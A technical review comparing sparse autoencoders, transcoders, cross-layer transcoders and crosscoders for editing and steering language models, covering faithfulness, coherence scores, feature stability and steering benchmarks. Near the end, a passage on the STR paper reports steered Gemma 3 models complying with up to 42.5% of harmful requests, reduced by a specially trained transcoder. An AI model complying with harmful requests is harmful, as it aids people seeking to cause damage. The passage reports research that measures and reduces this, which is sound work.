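Another reader asked whether the skipped step matters, since a single layer can compute this function. The researchers answered that a CLT should show how the model reaches its answer, and this model uses two layers. The objection is partly valid when the aim is only to predict outputs, but someone editing the model needs access to the steps.

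The researchers propose a test for whether two layers compute a concept in parallel, which is also relevant to double counting. They would block what the earlier layer passes to the later one. If the behaviour survives, the layers work in parallel and one shared feature is appropriate. If it fails, the later layer depends on the earlier one. The test requires knowing which direction carries the intermediate result. A CLT that has skipped the step can't identify that direction, but a per-layer transcoder might.

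They think summing the decoder lengths is the most promising change to training, though they had not tried it. Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3, had experimented with it a little and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the tanh penalty harder to calibrate. The table of penalties suggests one reason for the small effect. Summing the lengths removes the lower penalty for weak features, but the tanh levels off for strong ones, so one strong feature still adds only about half as much penalty as two.

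The researchers also suggest limiting each feature to a few layers. In an 80-layer model, letting each feature write to five layers would cut the decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. This should prevent the longest jumps, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers. A concept that spans all 80 layers would again need many features, so the editor would lose much of the convenience that motivated cross-layer features.

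### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

A per-layer transcoder is not a fully reliable standard for judging a CLT, because it can contain features that the model lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a single-layer model that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

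A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these two units for each position. Olah then made the input with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and writes all three outputs at once. The features for the first three positions also shifted so that they no longer responded to it.

This shortcut reduces the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. Such features became more likely as the repetition or the sparsity pressure increased. They affect editing much as a skipped step does, because ablating the extra feature on the repeated input removes three results that the model computes independently.

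The same mechanism may matter for the MIT licence, which appears word for word in many places. A dictionary trained on such text could memorise it even where the model uses general grammar. This could happen with either kind of transcoder, but Olah notes that matching the model's activations after every step limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model. That limit is looser for a CLT because a layer-1 feature can write to layer 10 after a single nonlinear step, while the model may have used ten MLPs to reach the same result.

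Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. This removed the extra feature in the toy model, although the features for the three positions remained slightly wrong. Olah doesn't expect or want a perfect match in a language model, because superposition probably blurs the Jacobian. Some of the disagreement that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma may therefore be harmless.

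Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested single-layer dictionaries on a language model with known units. Their five-layer model writes children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only eight may be active on any token. This forces the neurons to specialise, so a good dictionary should recover the vectors they write. The researchers gave a transcoder and an SAE the same number of total and active features.

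The transcoder had a normalised error of 1% at the tested layer, compared with 3.8% for the SAE. But the average cosine between a neuron's true output vector and the closest dictionary vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Subtracting the best multiple of a vector with a cosine of 0.709 leaves about 71% of the true vector's length. The average covers all neurons, including rarely active ones, so edits to common concepts may be more accurate.

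When the true units are known, setting neurons to zero can be enough to produce a large effect. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues zeroed the 11 neurons they had identified as the circuit, which cut that probability to about a fifth of its original value. They did not train a CLT on this model, although its known neurons would make it easier to detect steps that a CLT skips.

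## Tests of how many layers a crosscoder feature depends on

The checks against known circuits used transcoders. A more basic question for crosscoders is whether their features involve several layers at all, since training may leave most of a feature's encoder vectors with little influence on its activation. In May 2026, *fmxcoders* measured this with crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. The average feature wrote to nearly all eight layers, but its activation depended mainly on one or two.

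### Norm coherence and functional coherence

The paper uses two scores. Norm coherence compares the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}{\max_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|} .$$

Functional coherence compares how much the feature's activation changes when the researchers replace one layer's activations with zeros. They do this only in the crosscoder's input, so the language model itself runs as usual. If $z_i^{(-\ell)}$ is the activation without layer $\ell$, then

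$$S_i^\ell = \text{average of } \left|\frac{z_i - z_i^{(-\ell)}}{z_i}\right|, \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell} .$$

Both scores range from 1, when one layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally. For example, a hypothetical feature might have an activation of 10.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
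| Decoder length | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Contribution to the activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Relative change without this layer | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

Here the relative changes add up to 1, so functional coherence is 1 divided by the largest share. A score of 2 would mean that one layer supplies half of the activation. The other half could come from one more layer or from all seven, so a score of 2 only roughly means "two layers".

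Weak features can also score too high. These crosscoders keep only the largest activations in each batch, so a feature whose activation is barely large enough to be kept may drop to zero no matter which layer is left out. Every relative change is then 1 and the score is 8, even if one layer supplies most of the activation.

On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. Norm coherence was high partly because the researchers limited the number of active features but did not penalise long decoder vectors, so training did not discourage a feature from writing to additional layers. Lindsey and colleagues did penalise long decoder vectors in their crosscoders, and most of their features peaked at one layer.

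Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two approaches on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. When they limited only the number of active features, no feature wrote almost exclusively to one layer. When they penalized the decoder length at each layer, 28% of features did at the weakest penalty, which left about 2,700 features active per token, and about 1% did at the strongest, which left 63 active.

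### What this means for an edit

A feature's decoder vectors determine where an edit acts, while its encoder vectors determine how much the edit subtracts. Ablating the feature in the table at every layer would change all eight layers, even though layer 4 supplies most of the activation. Similarly, a CLT feature can write to many layers, but it reads from only one by design, so its functional coherence would be exactly 1. A low functional coherence score is therefore not in itself a reason to avoid cross-layer editing.

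We might even expect this when a concept persists in the residual stream, because the crosscoder has to write the concept at all eight layers to reconstruct them but needs to read it only once. Zeroing a layer doesn't distinguish a concept that is present only at layer 4 from one that is present at every layer but that the crosscoder happens to read at layer 4.

The score does affect the size of the edit. If a Copenhagen feature reads only layer 4, the amount an editor subtracts at layer 8 depends on how much of the concept was present at layer 4. If layer 7 adds further evidence of Copenhagen, the edit doesn't account for it. A per-layer stack that encodes the stream again at layer 8 would detect it.

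The number of layers a feature reads may also affect what the edit removes. As with a skipped step in a CLT, a Copenhagen feature that reads only layer 4 may also write part of the representation of Denmark at layer 8, in which case removing the feature would remove that part too.

Perturbation ablation is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it searches for changes that silence the encoder. If the encoder reads mostly layer 4, changes at layers 5 to 8 barely affect it, so the search tends to leave those layers mostly unedited. Any part of the concept that those layers compute independently remains. Encoding the edited run again would not reveal this, since that check also depends mostly on layer 4.

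If a feature depends almost entirely on layer 4, an editor could estimate its activation there and edit layer 4 and later layers in the same run, without the separate unedited run that an acausal crosscoder normally requires.

### Comparison with single-layer SAEs

*fmxcoders* also compared crosscoders with SAEs on reconstruction and sparse probing. For probing, the researchers chose the single feature whose activation best separated two classes of text, then measured its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They averaged the score over six sets of texts, including parliamentary speeches in different languages and product reviews. The test suits single-feature editing, which needs one feature that is active when the concept is present.

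Each cell below gives the unexplained variance, followed by the average F1 score. The last two columns are for modified crosscoders.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.4%, 65.7 | 13.0%, 67.6 | 6.4%, 78.3 | 6.7%, 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8%, 65.0 | 1.4%, 47.4 | 0.8%, 74.3 | 0.9%, 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.2%, 64.6 | 3.1%, 47.0 | 2.2%, 78.4 | 2.3%, 71.2 |
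| Gemma 2 2B | 13.0%, 64.8 | 21.9%, 51.2 | 13.7%, 81.9 | 13.9%, 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder reconstructed activations less well than the SAE on every model. Its F1 score was 14 to 18 points lower than the SAE's on the three larger models, but slightly higher on GPT-2 Small. The gap also varied by task. On Gemma, the crosscoder scored 69.9 on the parliamentary speeches and the SAE scored 68.3, but on review sentiment the crosscoder scored only 36.6 and the SAE scored 71.1.

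The comparison put the crosscoder at a disadvantage. Both dictionaries had 16,384 features and an average of 64 active per token, but the SAE had to reconstruct one layer and the crosscoder eight. Eight such SAEs would have 131,072 features, with 512 active per token. When Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate per-layer SAEs that had the same total number of features, the crosscoder had the lower loss. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model equally well than the separate SAEs did combined.

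The two dictionaries did not always cover the same layers either. The SAE settings come from *PolySAE* (2026), which used layer 19 of Gemma, while the crosscoder covered layers 9 to 16, so the raw squared errors of 1.58 for the SAE and 3.29 for the crosscoder are not directly comparable. The share of unexplained variance adjusts for the scale of the activations, but not for some layers being harder to reconstruct.

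Probing scores also depend on how a dictionary enforces sparsity. On Pythia-1.4B, an SAE in *PolySAE* that kept the 64 largest activations for every token scored 75.9, while one that kept an average of 64 per token across a batch scored 64.6. On Gemma, probing with five features instead of one raised the batch version's score by 12.6 points. A low score can therefore mean that a concept is spread over several features rather than missing from the dictionary, which is still a problem for anyone who wants to edit the concept by changing only one feature.

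*fmxcoders* reports that the crosscoder's disadvantage is even larger when measured by the distance between a feature's activations for the two classes. That distance depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vectors would double the distance without changing the reconstruction.

GPT-4o mini then rated each feature on whether it represented a meaning or a surface pattern, such as digits or punctuation. In the standard Gemma crosscoder, 405 features were semantic, 6,624 were surface patterns, and the other 9,355 didn't clearly fit either category. The standard crosscoders for the other models had between 128 and 399 semantic features. The researchers did not report these counts for SAEs, so it's unclear whether a stack of per-layer SAEs would offer more concepts to edit.

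### Sharing weights and hiding layers

*fmxcoders* changed the crosscoder in two ways. A standard crosscoder learns a separate encoder weight for every combination of stream coordinate $j$, feature $i$ and layer $\ell$. The factorised version instead calculates each weight from three small matrices:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell) .$$

One matrix is for the coordinate, one for the feature and one for the layer. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form, with its own matrices.

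For Gemma, each feature's encoder matrix has 17,440 entries, slightly fewer than the 18,432 encoder weights of a standard feature. All features share the eight layer matrices, which have 3,072 entries in total. The crosscoder is therefore about the same size as a standard one, but a feature's vectors at different layers are no longer learned independently.

The other change is random layer masking. During training, the researchers replaced each layer's input with zeros 5% of the time, independently for each token, but still required the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens therefore had at least one layer masked. A feature that reads only layer 4 is lost whenever that layer is masked, which worsens the reconstruction of every layer the feature writes to.

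Neither change alone raised functional coherence much above 2 on Pythia-410M, but together they raised it to about 4. Some increase was likely, because masking trains the crosscoder to work with the same zeroed layers that the test uses. The average feature was still far from depending equally on all eight layers.

At the extremes of the range in the modified Gemma crosscoder, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for supernatural beings 6.7, while features for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. The digit feature's norm coherence was 5.8, so it still wrote to most of the layers.

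The probing results suggest that the standard crosscoder's low scores were not mainly due to reading from few layers. Factorisation alone gave the highest F1 on every model, although it left functional coherence at about 2 on Pythia-410M. Adding masking lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. In further tests on Pythia-410M, stronger masking lowered it by up to 14 points.

With both changes, the number of semantic features rose to 3,319 on Gemma and to between 1,195 and 2,045 on the other models. The researchers did not count these features with factorisation alone, so we can't tell how much masking contributed. Factorisation added less than 10% to training time, but the best masking rate and matrix sizes seem to vary by model and dataset.

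They did not use any of these crosscoders to edit a model. Masking might give a steadier estimate of how much to subtract, because the feature's activation depends less on any one layer. But it would not prevent double-counting when an editor subtracts at all eight layers.

### Interactions between crosscoder features

The effect of removing a feature also depends on which other features are active. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't. A Copenhagen feature contributes 3 to the input and a feature for capital cities contributes 2, so the neuron outputs 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, and so does removing both. If only the Copenhagen feature is active, removing it does not change the neuron's output.

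An edit can still be faithful despite this, since the model may really require both concepts. But an effect measured on one prompt may not carry over to another.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* measured how much features overlap in this way. If neuron $k$ has input weights $w_k$ and output weights $o_k$, feature $j$ contributes $z_j\, w_k \cdot d_j$ to its input. The feature with the largest absolute contribution is the dominant one, and every other feature $j$ interacts with it by

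$$I_{jk} = \frac{\|o_k\|}{N}\,\big|z_j\, w_k \cdot d_j\big| ,$$

where $N$ adjusts for the size of the residual stream. The formula measures shared input and not the nonlinear effect itself, so it also counts features whose contributions simply add up. The researchers therefore repeated their ablations with a much slower method that measures how far a joint effect differs from the sum of separate ones, and the results were similar.

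The experiment used a small story-writing model and a crosscoder with 1,536 features, an average of 20 of which were active per token. A neuron's dominant feature supplied only about 30% of its total input, counting positive and negative contributions alike. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron and token in the second layer preserved 10% of the model performance that the full reconstruction recovered.

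Adding a moderate penalty on all non-dominant contributions during training raised the preserved share considerably, to 63%. The researchers could increase the dominant feature's share of the input from 30% to 60% with almost no rise in reconstruction error.

Stronger penalties did more harm than one would expect from the reconstruction error. At one setting, the dominant feature supplied 80% of the input and reconstruction error rose by only 20%, but in the second layer the full reconstruction recovered about half as much of the model's performance as before.

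These results are suggestive but indirect evidence about editing. The dominant feature can differ from neuron to neuron, so keeping one per neuron may keep many features overall. The researchers did not ablate one feature everywhere and check for side effects. They also did not measure SAE features, and their formula covers only MLPs, so it is unclear whether features in a stack of per-layer SAEs would interact less.

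Even the penalised crosscoder sometimes split a simple concept between features. It had two features for the verb "liked", with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between their directions, and one of them interacted strongly with a feature for "loved". Ablating one "liked" feature could therefore leave much of the concept in place.

Interactions might help an editor find such groups. The researchers grouped the features into 73 clusters by interaction strength. GPT-4o picked out the missing member of a cluster from five descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

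### Features that change between training runs

A feature may also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Delisle and Tan traced much of this dependence to massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few coordinates and tokens. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values make a single direction, the first principal component, account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

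A dictionary can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is $(6, 0)$, where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. One feature with direction $(1, 0)$ can reproduce it exactly, but so can two features with activation 5 each:

$$5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 5\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (6,\ 0) .$$

Limiting the number of active features barely favours any one solution, so different training runs find different ones. Ablating the first of the two features leaves $(3, -4)$, which has a large negative second component that was absent from the original activation.

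This can make a feature look important when it has no clear meaning of its own. In several models, removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. That supports the idea that much of the damage comes from disrupting this kind of cancellation.

Delisle and Tan mostly studied single-layer SAEs, but they also trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the reconstruction, and looked for a feature with a similar direction in another training run.

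| Crosscoder for layers 12 and 16 | Top 50 features found again | All active features found again | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7% | 72.7% | 35.0% |
| Dominant direction handled separately | 93.0% | 71.8% | 27.4% |

For the second row, they removed the dominant direction from each layer's activations before training and added it back after reconstruction. This made the most important features far more stable and improved the reconstruction of everything else, but it barely changed stability across the whole dictionary. More than a quarter of features still had no close match in another run. Someone editing a concept could therefore find a useful feature for it in one crosscoder and no equivalent in another.

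Ordinary SAEs on the same model also had this problem, with only 10% of the top 50 features recurring. Gemma 2 2B was much less affected, with 80.5% recurring, and its dominant direction accounted for a smaller share of the variance. An editor is most likely to pick one of these artefacts when choosing features by the size of their effects, and less likely to when looking for a Copenhagen feature by its meaning.

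An editor working with an existing SAE can leave out features that are partly aligned with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan tested this on edits meant to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, but not when another noun did. Each edit used five of the 50 top-ranked features. Leaving out the aligned features raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% on Pythia-1.4B and to 9.0% on GPT-2, while Gemma stayed at 64% to 65%.

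Penalising large activations also helps, because the two tilted features in the example need a total activation of 10, while the aligned one needs 6. On GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of recurring top SAE features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues already had such a penalty, so they may have avoided much of the problem. The standard crosscoders in *fmxcoders* had no such penalty, and the researchers trained each version only once, so it is unknown how many of their features would reappear in a second run.

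## Direct comparisons at equal change in the model's output

Kaneko and colleagues compared dictionaries by using them to steer models, which reconstruction error and probing don't test. They trained eight kinds, including SAEs, transcoders, CLTs and crosscoders, on eight models ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 2B. They used each kind to make the model's text more positive or negative, and its answers more truthful. CLTs and crosscoders steered better than per-layer SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations. Per-layer SAEs trained on the model's output did about as well as the cross-layer dictionaries, and usually slightly better.

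### Steering every method by the same amount

To find a direction for sentiment, Kaneko and colleagues ran positive and negative sentences from film reviews through each model. For every feature, they subtracted the average activation on the negative sentences from the average on the positive ones. This gives a contrast vector $v$ with one entry per feature. For truthfulness, they compared the correct answer with the incorrect answers to the same question, using 491 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. During generation they added a multiple of $v$ to the feature activations at every layer and passed on the decoded result:

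$$z'_i = z_i + \alpha v_i, \qquad \hat h'_\ell = c + \sum_i z'_i d_i .$$

The same $\alpha$ can change a model's output by very different amounts, depending on the dictionary. If the model carries changes forward, steering all 36 layers of GPT-2 Large with residual-stream SAEs adds the difference between positive and negative text 36 times, while a CLT adds it roughly once. The best strength also varies among CLTs. *Planning or Improvisation?* found best values between 1 and 25 for different combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. At equal $\alpha$, a method could therefore rank first only because it changes the output more.

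Kaneko and colleagues therefore chose $\alpha$ separately for each method, so that steering changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount. They measured the change by its KL divergence, averaged over many positions in the text:

$$D(\alpha) = \text{average of } \sum_x p_0(x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\alpha(x)} .$$

Here $p_\alpha(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ with steering and $p_0(x)$ is its probability without steering. The main comparison sets $D$ to 0.05 nats per token, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A change of this size would shift a 50–50 choice between two words to about 65–35. The researchers tried a range of steering strengths on text not used in the test, then interpolated between them to find the strength that gives the target $D$. The ranking stayed the same at 0.01 and 0.10 nats.

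The reference $p_0$ comes from a model in which the dictionary's output already replaces the activations at every layer, with $\alpha = 0$, not from the original model. The steering score therefore excludes the damage done by the replacement, which can be larger than the effect of steering. On general web text, replacing every layer of GPT-2 Large changed its output by 0.137 nats per token with transcoders and by 0.083 with the researchers' own dictionaries. They don't report this figure for SAEs, CLTs or crosscoders, so any of these could steer efficiently even if the replacement had already badly degraded the model.

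### Results on GPT-2 Large

For the sentiment test, each model continued a sentence for 50 tokens and a classifier rated the continuation. The score is the average change in the classifier's probability of "positive" when steering in either direction, so a score of 0.170 means a change of 17 percentage points. The truthfulness gain is the increase in accuracy on 163 multiple-choice questions, where the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability.

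| Dictionary | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain | Output change from replacing one layer (nats) | Further change from ablating top features (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| TopK SAE | 0.162 | 0.352 | 0.081 | 0.112 |
| CLT | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.067 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.178 | 0.412 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
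| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| S2S | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.046 | 0.229 |

A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. An end-to-end SAE learns from the model's output. S2S (sparse-to-sparse), the researchers' own method, trains each layer's features to predict which features will be active at the next layer, and trains the last layer's features to reproduce the model's output.

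The pattern was similar on the other models. CLTs and crosscoders beat the basic SAE in all 16 combinations of model and task. End-to-end SAEs beat CLTs in all 16 and crosscoders in 14. Many of these differences are small, and Kaneko and colleagues tested only the differences between S2S and the other methods for significance. With five training runs per method, a gap like the one between 0.174 and 0.178 could easily be due to chance. S2S had the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations and was significantly better than every alternative in 12.

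The shared encoder, which uses the same encoder weights at every layer but a separate decoder for each, came last on both tasks in GPT-2 Large. Sharing features across layers therefore doesn't help by itself, perhaps because one encoder has to work for layers that represent things differently.

The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large. If these are fractions of the questions, steering with S2S made GPT-2 Large correct on about 50 more questions in every hundred. A model with 774 million parameters is unlikely to have stored that many answers. The contrast vector may instead encode how TruthfulQA words its correct answers, which would help because the model only has to choose between written answers. The sentiment test has a similar weakness, since its classifier was trained on the same collection of reviews used to compute the contrast vector. These problems affect every method, so the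 ranking may still hold, but the scores probably overstate how well any method controls truthfulness or sentiment in general.

For the two right-hand columns, Kaneko and colleagues replaced the model's activations one layer at a time. They measured how much the output changed, then how much further it changed when they also ablated the 1, 2, 4 or 8 most active features. End-to-end SAEs do well on the first measure partly because training directly minimises it. A high value on the second means that a few features account for much of the effect on the output.

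That second result does not depend only on how active the features are. Ablating the top features changed the output 1.52 times as much as ablating other features matched for activation with S2S, and 1.37 times as much with end-to-end SAEs. The researchers did not report this check for cross-layer dictionaries. Their CLT's decoder vectors also vary in length, so its most active features are not necessarily the ones that write the most. The test covers one layer at a time, so it gives little evidence about the effect of removing a cross-layer feature from every layer it writes to.

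### SAEs trained on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed this kind of SAE because reconstruction treats all variation in the activations alike, whether or not the model uses it. An SAE with limited capacity can spend features on patterns that hardly affect the output. Their SAE replaces the activations at one layer, the rest of the model runs on its reconstruction, and training compares the resulting predictions $\hat p$ with the original predictions $p$:

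$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{E2E}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The language model's weights stay fixed. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, an ordinary SAE needed an average of 69 active features per token to keep the model's prediction loss within about 0.145 of its original value, while the end-to-end version needed 28. The end-to-end version also had fewer pairs of features with nearly the same direction, which suggests less feature splitting. Someone editing a concept could therefore have fewer features to find.

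This loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the original activations. Braun and colleagues found that activations at later layers differed from the original model's much more than with an ordinary SAE, even though the predictions were equally good. The altered model may therefore compute the same answer differently, and an edit designed in it could change the answer in the right way through a computation that the original model never performs. Bushnaq and colleagues raised the same concern about transcoders trained on outputs.

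Braun and colleagues reduced the problem by also penalising differences in activations at all later layers. This version needed 37 active features for slightly better predictions, and it kept activations in later layers about as close to the original as an ordinary SAE does. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE. The extra training can be shorter. McDougall and colleagues only fine-tuned a few finished SAEs for Gemma 3, using a mixture of reconstruction error and output error.

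### Training target or number of layers

Kaneko and colleagues' results let us compare two ways of improving a per-layer SAE: letting its features span layers, and training it on the model's output. Each cell gives the sentiment shift and then the truthfulness gain on GPT-2 Large.

| | Trained to reconstruct activations | Trained on the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Features for one layer | TopK SAE: 0.162, 0.352 | End-to-end SAE: 0.174, 0.432 |
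| Features spanning layers | CLT: 0.170, 0.391; crosscoder: 0.178, 0.412 | Not tested |

Switching from the TopK SAE to a crosscoder adds 0.016 and 0.060, while training the SAE on the model's output instead adds 0.012 and 0.080. The two changes help by similar amounts, so the training target may matter as much as spanning layers. Testing a crosscoder trained on the model's output would show whether the benefits add up. Bushnaq and colleagues trained CLTs on a model's output but did not use them to steer.

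The S2S results also suggest that the training target matters. Each S2S feature covers one layer, and the first training phase teaches the features to predict the next layer's activations. With only that phase, the sentiment shift was 0.155, the same as for ordinary transcoders. The second phase, which trains them to predict the next layer's features instead, raised the shift to 0.197. Part of this improvement depends on tuning, since the shift varied between 0.164 and 0.197 when only the number of active features allowed in the two phases changed.

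Not all of the other dictionaries were tuned this way. Kaneko and colleagues matched them to the number of active features that worked best for S2S, 32 at each layer, although a CLT or a crosscoder might do better with another number. The function that enforces sparsity also differs between methods. Their CLT uses JumpReLU, and an SAE with JumpReLU scored 0.155 for sentiment, compared with 0.162 for the TopK version. When both use JumpReLU, which may be the fairer comparison, the gap between SAE and CLT is 0.015 instead of 0.008.

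The CLT has far more parameters than a per-layer stack, which gives it an advantage. The end-to-end SAEs still matched it, although they took longer to train.

*PolySAE* lets the decoder of a single-layer SAE add terms for combinations of features. The researchers steered GPT-2 Small with pairs of features that together suggest a third concept, such as Canada and oil for the Keystone pipeline. For 21 of 27 concepts, the modified SAE moved the intended word further up the model's ranking than an ordinary SAE did. The researchers did not match the two methods for overall change in output, so some of this improvement may reflect stronger steering. Still, this is another case in which a single-layer SAE steers better after a change unrelated to spanning layers.

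### What the contrast vector can and cannot test

Kaneko and colleagues' edit uses every feature whose average activation differs between the two sets of text, at every layer. Decoding is linear and the offset $c$ cancels, so for an SAE the vector added at each layer is

$$\alpha \sum_i v_i d_i = \alpha\,\big(\text{mean } \hat h_\ell \text{ on positive text} - \text{mean } \hat h_\ell \text{ on negative text}\big).$$

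The same holds for a crosscoder at each layer it covers. If both reconstructed the activations perfectly, they would add identical vectors, even if they divided the concept into features differently. The comparison therefore measures which parts of the average difference the reconstruction preserves, and how much the replacement disturbs the model. Training on the output helps, perhaps because it favours keeping the parts that affect the model's predictions.

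With perfect reconstruction, the formula reduces to ordinary steering with the average difference in activations, which requires no dictionary. Kaneko and colleagues did not report how well this baseline works at 0.05 nats per token, so we can't tell whether any of these dictionaries improved on it.

They also did not test the edit that motivates cross-layer features, which is finding one feature and clamping or ablating it everywhere with a single change. A contrast vector can combine any number of features, so a dictionary has no advantage if it represents the concept with only one. Steering towards negative sentiment adds the vector for positive sentiment with the opposite sign, which does not remove the concept of positive sentiment.

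All the edits also discarded the reconstruction error. Keeping it would have made reconstruction matter less to the result and might have changed the ranking.

Matching the output change only partly controls for side effects. Two methods can both produce a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token when one mostly changes the probabilities of words that express sentiment and the other changes those of unrelated words. The researchers acknowledge that equal KL does not guarantee equal specificity. They also set the steering strengths using film reviews and TruthfulQA questions, so the same edit could have a larger effect on arithmetic or code. They did not measure how steering affects performance on unrelated tasks.

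### Why two papers rank crosscoders differently

Kaneko and colleagues rank crosscoders above SAEs, but *fmxcoders* ranks standard crosscoders below SAEs in reconstruction on all four of its models and in single-feature probing on three of them. Three models appear in both papers. On GPT-2 Small, the crosscoder scores higher than the SAE in both steering and probing. On Pythia-410M and Gemma 2 2B, it scores higher in steering but lower in probing, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

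The different measures probably explain much of it. Suppose a dictionary splits a concept into five features that have the same direction but are each active on a different fifth of the relevant texts. The best single feature has no false positives but misses 80% of the texts, so its F1 score is only 33%. A dictionary with one feature for the whole concept would score 100%. The decoded contrast vector is the same in both cases, because it adds the five features together. A crosscoder could therefore do badly in *fmxcoders* and well in Kaneko and colleagues' test because it splits concepts more finely.

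The crosscoder in *fmxcoders* was also at a disadvantage because it had the same dictionary size and sparsity limits as a single-layer SAE. Divided among its eight layers, that is only 2,048 features per layer, with eight active on an average token.

It is less clear that Kaneko and colleagues gave their crosscoders more capacity. They report 16 features per residual-stream dimension at each layer, or 36,864 for Gemma, but not the crosscoder's total. A crosscoder with as many features as all 26 SAEs together would have about 115 billion weights, or 230 GB at 16-bit precision, so theirs was probably smaller. If it had only 36,864 features, with 32 active across the whole model, it was more tightly constrained per layer than the one in *fmxcoders* and still steered better than the SAEs. Size would then not explain the disagreement.

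*fmxcoders* uses a batch-wise sparsity rule that lowered SAEs' probing scores in *PolySAE*. The rule may matter less for steering, since switching to it in Kaneko and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Large lowered the SAE's sentiment shift only from 0.162 to 0.158.

The papers also disagree about how well crosscoders preserve what the model computes, and splitting does not explain this. They possibly disagree because *fmxcoders* measures squared error in the activations, while Kaneko and colleagues measure the change in the output. A standard crosscoder reads later layers, which contain more direct information about the model's prediction. Its reconstruction of an early layer could include some of that information, and so preserve the output well despite a larger squared error. Kaneko and colleagues do not explain how they handled this dependence on later layers when they steered every layer during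 generation.

Someone who wants to edit one feature should probably give more weight to the probing result, although a feature that detects a concept doesn't necessarily control it. Neither paper edits the same concept both ways, with one crosscoder feature and with the matching features in a stack of SAEs.

### Tests that measure side effects

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, measured the side effects of steering with a transcoder that replaces a single MLP. They trained the transcoder on the model's outputs to make steering strengthen a chosen behaviour, to keep responses to harmful requests the same under that steering, and to keep the model behaving normally when steering is off. They then froze the transcoder and fitted new steering vectors to its features.

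The chosen behaviour was a preference for accepting correction from humans. The side effect was how often the steered model complied with harmful requests. With vectors fitted only to the chosen behaviour, the steered original Gemma 3 4B complied with 42.5% of harmful requests from datasets not used in training. With the trained transcoder in place, it complied with 14.4%, and the chosen behaviour was about as strong. On Gemma 3 12B, compliance fell from 35.0% to 12.9%.

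Yu and colleagues held the length of the added vector constant, not the change in the model's output. This matters less on Gemma 3 4B, where the two versions had nearly the same effect on the chosen behaviour. Their result shows that the training target can greatly reduce one side effect, even when the dictionary covers only one layer. But they trained the transcoder to avoid that side effect, so someone removing the concept of Copenhagen would have to know in advance which other abilities to protect. The replacement also discards the MLP's reconstruction error.

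### Comparing transcoders directly

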